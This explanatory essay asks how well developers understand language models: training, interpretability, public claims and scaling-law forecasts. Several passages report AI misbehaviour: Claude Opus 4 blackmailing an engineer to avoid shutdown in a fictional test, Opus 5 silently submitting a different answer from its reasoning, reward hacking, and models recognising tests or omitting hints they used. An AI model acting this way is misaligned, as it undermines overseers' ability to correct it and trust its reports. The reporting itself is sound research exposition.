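# How Much AI Developers Understand About Why Their Models Behave as They Do

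## How a language model is made and which parts its developers write

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do "agents" that write software or search the web for people. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers.

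Part of the disagreement about how well developers understand their language models comes from the way the models are made. In ordinary software, engineers write the instructions that produce the behaviour. For a language model, they write a comparatively short program and a training procedure. The procedure sets billions of numbers inside the program, and the behaviour depends on those numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. The paper's 29 co-authors, several of them from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work in or near mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

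### The architecture, and a neuron worked by hand

Developers begin with an architecture, the layout of the computation. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within the layers, a step called attention adds information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" can shift away from the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

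People choose all of this and can state it exactly. The fullest public example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process of making a family of six models. The architecture of the largest model takes up one column of a table: 61 layers, vectors of 6,144 numbers, a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and about two dozen other settings. This design has about 379 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

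A neuron's parameters are its weights and its bias. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds the bias, which is a constant (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). It then applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A simple neuron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. The output is called the neuron's activation. It depends on the inputs, while the weights and bias stay fixed after training. This neuron, which we will call Both, is easy to describe in words because it is active only when both inputs are 1.

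Jurafsky and Martin combine Both with two more neurons to build a network that detects whether exactly one of the inputs is on. The first, which might be called Sum, has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. The second, Answer, multiplies Sum's activation by 1 and Both's by −2, then adds the results.

| Inputs | Sum | Both | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
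| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine parameters. It also has a feature, which is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. In this case, an active Both neuron stands for "both inputs are on". The three neurons form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out a recognisable computation. The textbook specifies all nine parameter values, which nobody does for a real model.

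### Pretraining

Training starts from random parameters. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. A method called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction.

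For example, suppose the correct output in the training data is 0.8 when the inputs to the neuron Both are 1 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The neuron's output is 1, so the loss is 0.04. Lowering either weight or the bias lowers the output by the same amount, so the algorithm subtracts 0.02 from each. The new output is 0.98 + 0.98 − 1.02 = 0.94, and the loss falls to about 0.02. A person chose the data, the formula for the loss and the size of the step, and the algorithm calculated the new weights of 0.98 from them.

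The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this way. Much of the family's pretraining text, roughly 10 trillion tokens, is synthetic, meaning that the team's own software pipelines generated it. Because mistakes at this stage are expensive, the team settled the main choices beforehand on small models, using a fitted rule for the step size that is related to scaling laws (formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computation). The model then went through "mid-training" on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more selected material, which also increased the amount of text it can handle at once from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

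By this point the developer can know the code, data and objective exactly, and can plot the loss at every step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the features inside the model as patterns that the optimisation process finds at every layer, without anyone coding them by hand.

### Examples, rewards and the system prompt

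A pretrained model continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. The stages that turn it into one are called post-training. In one of these stages, fine-tuning on examples, people or other models write demonstrations of good answers, and developers use gradient descent to train the model further to predict them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without a demonstration to copy, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from human raters who label the answers they prefer or from a program that checks the result. The K2 team trained five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, which included learning when to abstain. Each copy acted in a setting such as a sandboxed computer,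 a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one model. The merge took a few minutes, kept most of the gains, and could be done without knowing what any individual parameter does.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer writes the rule that assigns the reward, but the model may learn to earn it in a way the developer did not intend. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

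The closed developers publish much less, but their outlines follow the same order. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, post-training aimed to align the model's behaviour with the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution. People wrote the constitution and anyone can read it, but Anthropic has to test the finished model to find out how closely its behaviour matches. Developers in general test a model after they have made it, often with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known correct answers. The K2 team tested its merged model, found that it handled unfamiliar formats for running agents badly, and added a last round of fine-tuning to address this.

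The developer, or a business that builds on the model, can begin a conversation with a system prompt, which gives the model instructions in plain language without changing its parameters. The author of a system prompt knows every word of it but still has to measure its effect. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers can also add safeguards outside the model when they release it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable, the version for the general public, has added safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal from Fable may therefore come from the model or from these safeguards, and a user cannot always tell which.

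### Why having every number does not amount to an explanation

In one sense, nothing about a language model is hidden from its developer. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the hardware well, that the software defines the calculation as a series of matrix multiplications, and that people specify the objective themselves. They also describe many abilities and behaviours that researchers fail to predict from the objective, the training data and the architecture. A developer who has the parameters can run the model on any prompt and see the output, but this doesn't show why the model produced that output, and it may be a poor guide to what the model will do with the next prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the developer's position to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron, but still being unable to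 explain what the brain does.

The nine-parameter network can be understood because it is tiny. It has only four possible inputs, and the table above covers them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens has about 63 billion possible two-token prompts, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Each neuron in the small network also does only one thing. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found single neurons in large networks respond to several kinds of feature, so they turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features) to look for better units of analysis.

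Jurafsky and Martin knew which function they wanted before they wrote down the weights. Someone who examines a trained model also has to guess what procedure it uses, and it may be one that no person would use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, as in adding hours on a clock. People might solve it by adding and carrying, but the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only in retrospect. There is also no fixed way to translate weights into meanings, because infinitely many settings of the weights can compute the same simple function.

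Researchers can still learn about the inside of a model, because they can read and alter its parameters and activations. Quanta Magazine reports that they have identified the procedures behind some simple tasks, such as easy arithmetic or retrieving a word from earlier in a sentence. How opaque a model is depends on the behaviour being studied.

### What developers can see and outsiders cannot

Someone who uses a closed model through a website also lacks access to its parameters and activations, and sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The company could provide that access by publishing what it has, but the numbers would still be unexplained, even to its own staff.

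The parameters are only part of what a developer holds. The *K2-Horizon* team also released 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 repositories of code. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) publishes a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, the fine-tuning examples, and the pairs of better and worse answers that it used. Many developers let anyone download their model's parameters, but the K2 team notes that they rarely include the data, the intermediate states and the decisions behind them. Anthropic keeps even the parameters private, and its system card for Fable 5.1 describes the training data in one paragraph, as "a proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data.

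*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. What developers keep secret has changed less. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds the entire industry opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects society.

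Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much difference private records make. The company used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million of the model's attempts at tasks late in its training, drawn from thousands of different environments, and could compare the model's private reasoning with the answers it submitted. In one task, the model had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then submitted 0.82 without comment. An outsider who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect a discrepancy. Anthropic also holds earlier snapshots of its models and "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and it monitors its own staff's use. It shares some of this with selected outside evaluators, who it says may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

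These records still leave gaps. Opus 5 was less likely than three earlier Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which reversed a recent trend, and Anthropic wrote that the origins of the change were unclear. The K2 team had complete records, but its small models still tended to fall into repetitive loops after extensive training on long tasks, and reinforcement learning on mathematics left the smallest model's output with too little variety. The team responded to the loops with a short extra stage of training on examples of the looping, and to the loss of variety by alternating mathematics with coding. It knew which kind of training had caused each fault, so it could choose a remedy without first finding out which parameters were responsible.

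## Turning a claim of understanding into something that can be checked

One person could fairly say that the K2 team understood its models, because it could repair their faults, and another could fairly say that it did not. Public arguments about frontier models often go wrong in the same way, because people use "understand" to refer to different kinds of knowledge.

### What investors, executives and critics have said

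In a November 2023 open letter to President Biden on AI policy, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that advocates of safety rules often called AI models "black boxes", but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superhuman AI, quotes the full passage. It reports that the firm also made the claim to the UK Parliament, where a House of Lords committee received the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models*. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum that December in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), without specifying which advances he meant.

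Casado defended open-source AI by arguing that when anyone can read a program's code, thousands of people will look for its flaws. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but extra readers do not make a language model's parameters easier to interpret.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. He also called it "massively against the scientific consensus", according to Lovely's article on the firm's lobbying, *Lies and deception*. Casado later retracted the claim. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect".

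The best-known statement on the other side is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he explained, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it produces one word rather than another. He narrowed the claim in a footnote, comparing the developers' position to our knowledge of snowflakes or economies, which we understand in principle but not in detail. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years.

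OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has sounded less worried. He told Harvard Magazine (2024) that people can understand these systems "in important ways", but he was not sure that anyone could work out exactly what every artificial neuron does, or that this was the right goal.

By September 2026, developers had much more capable models but still did not claim to understand them fully. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected several statements from the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Altman wrote of increasingly capable AI that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that the field would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Google DeepMind, which had released a large set of interpretability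 tools the previous December, described them as a microscope for looking inside models.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, accused the AI industry of making its products seem more mysterious, even sublime, than they are. He wrote that "we know how LLMs work", describing them as associating words in a vast vector space. He accepted that nobody can trace how a model derived specific correlations from its training data, but he argued that the industry was drawing attention away from things it could disclose right away, such as system prompts and training data.

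### Whether anyone needs to understand the model

At a summit in Geneva in 2024, an interviewer asked Altman whether a lack of understanding was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. According to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works*, he replied that people generally consider the systems safe and robust. He added that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron, but we can ask people to explain their thinking. He had made the same comparison that January, when the World Economic Forum (2024) quoted him as expecting AI systems to describe their reasoning step by step in natural language. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that no AI company disputed that its models were opaque, and that the companies argued one need not fully understand a technology "to tame or trust it".

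Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI at Princeton, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. For example, a filter can check a model's answers without any information about how the model produced them. Kapoor warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand how it works internally.

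The phrase is also the title of an earlier paper about software in general, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018). The paper argued that people can always understand a system through its design and purpose, or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. They may not need to understand the precise mechanism, "just as we do not understand how humans make decisions". But Kroll called it malpractice to deploy a system without establishing that it is fit for its purpose. He imagined a credit model that had learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. He would reject it even if clothing predicted income very well, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and the model would be open to manipulation.

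Medicine offers the most developed comparison. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that surgeons are also allowed to operate although nobody has a theory of how they think. The public relies instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper calls for similar arrangements for AI, with approval for one use at a time. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its abilities. Medicine does not always meet this standard itself. A review cited in the paper found plans for a prospective study after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US regulator.

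All these arguments rely on testing, and test results carry over to real use only if the test questions resemble customers' requests. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of some unusual kind. If 1% of the test questions are of the unusual kind, the measured failure rate will be about 1.2%. If 25% of customers' requests are of that kind, the same model will fail on 5.75% of their requests.

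A developer who knows what customers ask can correct for the difference. It is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Amodei wrote that testing a model for deceit from the outside is like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. Altman's suggestion to ask the model for its reasons has the same weakness. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models often don't mention a hint they used.

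Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to find a deceptive aim, but say it should not decide whether a system is deployed, partly because finding a problem does not fix it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations far more reliably than the model acted on them in its answers, a gap of 53 percentage points.

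The case for doing without an explanation is therefore strongest when the task is narrow, someone can check each output and monitoring continues after release. It is weaker for an agent that works unsupervised in settings its testers never saw. It doesn't show in either situation that developers understand their models. Kapoor and Konrad's group argue that people can get assurance about a model's behaviour while its internals remain opaque, so their argument is about knowing how a model behaves rather than why.

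### Four objects and four tests

With a language model, a person might claim to understand any of four objects:

- Training: what the data, the objective and the rewards do to the model.
- Abilities: what the finished model can do, including things that nobody has yet asked of it.
- Internals: how the parameters and activations produce a particular output.
- Behavioural guarantees: what someone can promise about the model's conduct in use, for instance that it will not help with a cyberattack.

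The three statements from September 2026 concern different kinds of understanding. Altman wrote about what capable AI will do to the world, which has more to do with abilities than with internals. Hubinger discussed auditing, which supports guarantees, and Google DeepMind discussed internals. VandeHei and Allen presented the statements together as evidence that the industry cannot fully control AI because it does not fully understand it, but none of the three establishes that on its own.

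The next step is to choose a test, and an investigation from 2024 shows the options. Many language models at the time would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated the mistake in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that they had already recorded which text most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked Llama about 9.9 and 9.11, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9.

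To *predict* a behaviour is to state it before observing it. If dates and verses cause the mistake, the model should make it less often when the question is about 9.9 and 9.11 kilograms. A prediction written down in advance can turn out to be wrong, whereas an explanation made afterwards might have fitted the opposite answer just as easily.

To *explain* a behavior is to identify its cause at a useful level of detail. Llama multiplies matrices to produce its correct answers as well as its wrong ones, so matrix multiplication alone cannot explain this mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare explanations at that level to explaining a car's differential, which lets two wheels turn at different speeds, by talking about quantum fields.

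To *change on purpose* means to alter the supposed cause and get the expected result. The Transluce researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, and the model then gave the right answer. That result is better evidence than the activations alone, which might have accompanied the mistake without contributing to it.

To *bound* a behaviour is to say how often it can still go wrong, and under what conditions. Here someone would have to estimate how often the altered model still misjudges decimals, across all the ways people ask about them. One corrected answer is not enough to estimate this. Bounding is usually the hardest test, and it is the one that matters for the risk reports in which developers argue that a model is safe enough to release.

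Combining the objects with the tests gives sixteen possible claims, each of which calls for its own evidence.

| | Predict | Explain | Change on purpose | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Forecast the loss of a large run before it starts | Identify the data or reward that produced a behaviour | Alter the data or reward and get the intended behaviour | Give the largest likely error in the forecast |
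| Abilities | Forecast the score on a new task | Say what makes the model good at one task and bad at another | Add or remove one ability and leave the others intact | Give the most the model could do with the best tools and prompts |
| Internals | Forecast an output from the activations | Name the features and circuits behind an answer | Suppress a feature and get the expected output | Say how much of the computation the explanation leaves out |
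| Behavioural guarantees | Forecast the rate of a failure after release | Say why a safeguard works or fails | Install a rule that also holds for unfamiliar requests | Give a maximum failure rate and the conditions for it |

Success in one cell doesn't guarantee success in the next. For example, the K2 team passed a test of change on its small models' loops without explaining the loops in terms of parameters. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, is an example of a full row for internals. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do.

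### Which model, which inputs, what baseline

How far a claim of understanding applies depends partly on which model was studied. The Transluce finding concerns a small open model from 2024, and someone would have to repeat the work on a frontier model to know whether it holds there. Dates also matter because a developer may understand last year's model better than the one it has just released.

The range of inputs also matters. An explanation of one arithmetic question may not cover another, and a safety result for short conversations may not apply to an agent that works for several days.

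The third detail is the baseline, the result a simpler method would achieve. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in some collection, and a researcher uses its activations to predict refusals with 95% accuracy. Anyone could match that accuracy by predicting a refusal every time. For attempts to change a model's behavior, the natural baseline is asking for the change in the prompt. Konrad and colleagues cite a comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than methods based on sparse autoencoders did.

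Andreessen Horowitz's statement concerns a model's internals, since the firm was writing about the logic behind a model's conclusions, and the relevant test is explanation. But the firm did not specify a model, inputs or a measure of success, so a reader cannot tell what would count as evidence for the claim. Pessimistic claims can be just as hard to check. Yudkowsky and Soares say that interpretability has reached less than one-thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, and add that they did not calculate the figure.

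### "We know how LLMs work" and "we do not understand"

Salvaggio's claim and Amodei's appear to contradict each other. Salvaggio is talking about training and the general design of the program, and his test for understanding them is whether someone can explain the principles behind them. At that level his claim is true, and it can cover all language models and all inputs because it does not distinguish one output from another.

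Its limits show when Salvaggio applies it to a particular case. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read that an engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. The model produced a blackmail threat in 84% of runs. Salvaggio found this unsurprising, because the prompt left only blackmail or acceptance of the shutdown, and the model followed statistical patterns that the prompt had shaped. But the same explanation would have fitted a rate of 20%. To show that it can predict behavior, he would have to forecast the rate for a named model in a new scenario and do better than a simple guess, such as that models nearly always choose the more dramatic option.

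He also discussed an experiment in which Claude reported fraud in an imaginary drug trial, which he attributed to an instruction to "act boldly". That explanation is easier to check, because a researcher could delete the instruction, run the scenario many times and count how often the model still reports the fraud.

Amodei is also writing about explanation, mainly of the models' internals. He compares them with ordinary software, in which a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, and by that standard he was right about the models of April 2025. His sentence would be too strong if it meant that nobody understood anything inside them, since his own essay contains counterexamples. In one, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, which produced a model that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had changed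 the model's behavior on purpose, but by adjusting only one feature. Amodei put the number of features found in one medium-sized model at more than 30 million, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that developers cannot fully set the limits on their models' behaviour because they cannot see inside them. This claim about guarantees needs separate evidence. Kapoor's filters are a partial answer, since they can block some harmful outputs whatever happens inside the model, but somebody still has to measure how many they miss.

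Salvaggio and Amodei largely agree on the facts. Salvaggio wrote that Amodei was "speaking accurately" about the connected neurons, and Amodei acknowledges in his footnote that developers set the architecture, the data and the algorithm. The two men disagree mainly about how much the unexplained part matters.

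## Checking forecasts of training loss

The strongest evidence that developers understand their models comes from pretraining. A frontier developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it first trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to predict the largest model's loss. The forecast is easy to check because the developer can record it before the run and compare it with the final loss.

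### The formula, worked for two models

The best-known formula for such a curve, or scaling law, comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can always tell which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.34, for example, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by about 21%.

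The five constants have to come from experiments. The team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used an optimiser to find the constants that brought the formula's losses closest to the measured ones, with a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. Because an optimiser can settle on constants that fit less well than others it hasn't tried, they ran it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result, which was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

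We can use these constants to compare two of the team's larger models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, which gives 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
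| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (before rounding the terms) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but a much larger data penalty, so the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, though only by 0.057. Gopher's predicted loss of 1.993 means that it gives the correct token a probability of about 13.6% on average (a geometric average), compared with 14.4% for Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, a gap that nobody could have calculated from the formula.

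### Two good fits that gave different advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had made scaling laws influential with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies the loss by about 0.95. They also concluded that the best model size grows as computation to the power of 0.73, so most of any extra computation should go into a bigger model and little into more text. Many developers followed this advice, and most of the largest models of the time, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

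Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5, which means that a developer with ten times the computation should make both the model and its training text about three times larger. They predicted that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been a better use of the computation used to train Gopher, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. As predicted, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, although they warned that some of the test material might have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set. Chinchilla also did better on most benchmarks.

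They suspected that Kaplan's group had gone wrong by using the same schedule for the step size in all its runs, whatever their length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They began with a set-up like Kaplan's and corrected it one piece at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

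| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up, when the step size is still rising | 0.60 |
| Also match the later decay of the step size to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group got 0.73 by adjusting its original estimate of 0.88 for the effects of batch size. The suspected cause made little difference, and the exponent reached 0.50 without it. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, which make up a large share of a very small model. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's formula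 at Kaplan's model sizes and counted parameters as Kaplan did, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, a power law accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their estimates of the best model size, so the mistaken exponent did not come from a poor fit. A curve can match all the small runs and still lead to bad choices for a large one.

### Errors in the published constants

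In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later found that the constants in Chinchilla's formula were wrong too. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it for 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart.

The Chinchilla paper rounded β, the exponent for data, from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, this inflates the part of the predicted loss that comes from limited data by about 13%. The optimiser used to fit the constants also stopped too early, because the team averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them. One of the lead authors confirmed the early stop, which also explained a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would require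 about 600,000 training runs. The published constants also implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20.

The refitted constants are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and they do imply a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. With them, the predicted loss is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's is still lower, but by less than half as much as before. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the same chart and found that the confidence interval should have been more than forty times wider than originally reported. The exponent itself stayed at about 0.50, so the practical advice had been sound.

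### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast by a frontier developer appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with up to 10,000 times less computation, and fitted a simpler formula to their losses: L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computation used in training and c corresponds to E. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

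The forecast is impressive, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. OpenAI published a chart without stating the size of the error, and it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute.

OpenAI also used models trained with 1,000 times less computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The published curve covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only on problems that small models can solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate.

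The same report describes a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. OpenAI listed this ability among those that "remain hard to predict".

### How accurate the forecasts are now

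By 2026, outsiders could examine a forecast of this kind in detail. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, registered a prediction of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, and released the models and the data behind its charts. According to the model card for a smaller member of the same family, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed 300 times less computation than the run. The run was small by frontier standards, with about a sixth of the computation used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

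*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) did a broader test on runs that other researchers had already finished. It fitted curves to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and used the curves to predict the loss of 24 larger ones. A power law was off by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible curve by 0.79%.

These errors are larger than they look. On a loss of 2.0, an error of 1.34% is 0.027, about the same as the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla under the refitted constants. With those constants, only 0.18 of Gopher's loss of 2.00 is reducible, and the rest is E, which no amount of training can remove. An error of 0.027 is therefore about 15% of the part that a developer can influence, while an error of 0.2% would be about 2% of it.

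Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in computation. Under Pearce and Song's formula, the refitted constants imply that the reducible loss falls as computation to the power of −0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times as much computation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run, the rival curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

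Part of that spread came from imperfect optimisation, but better optimisation does not always remove it. In an artificial example, two fits both within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei, of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, also provide an algorithm that calculates the full range of predictions from nearly optimal fits. Publishing that range would come much closer to bounding the forecast's error than publishing a single number, though calculating it still requires assuming that the formula has the right shape.

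That assumption matters most when there are few small runs to learn from. *Skaling* (2026) compared Chinchilla's formula with a rival that combines the size and data terms differently. The two had almost the same error on the most distant predictions when fitted to a full set of runs, but with a sparse set, the error of Chinchilla's formula was about six times as large. The term E matters too. In another of its tests, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* found that a power law without E predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters.

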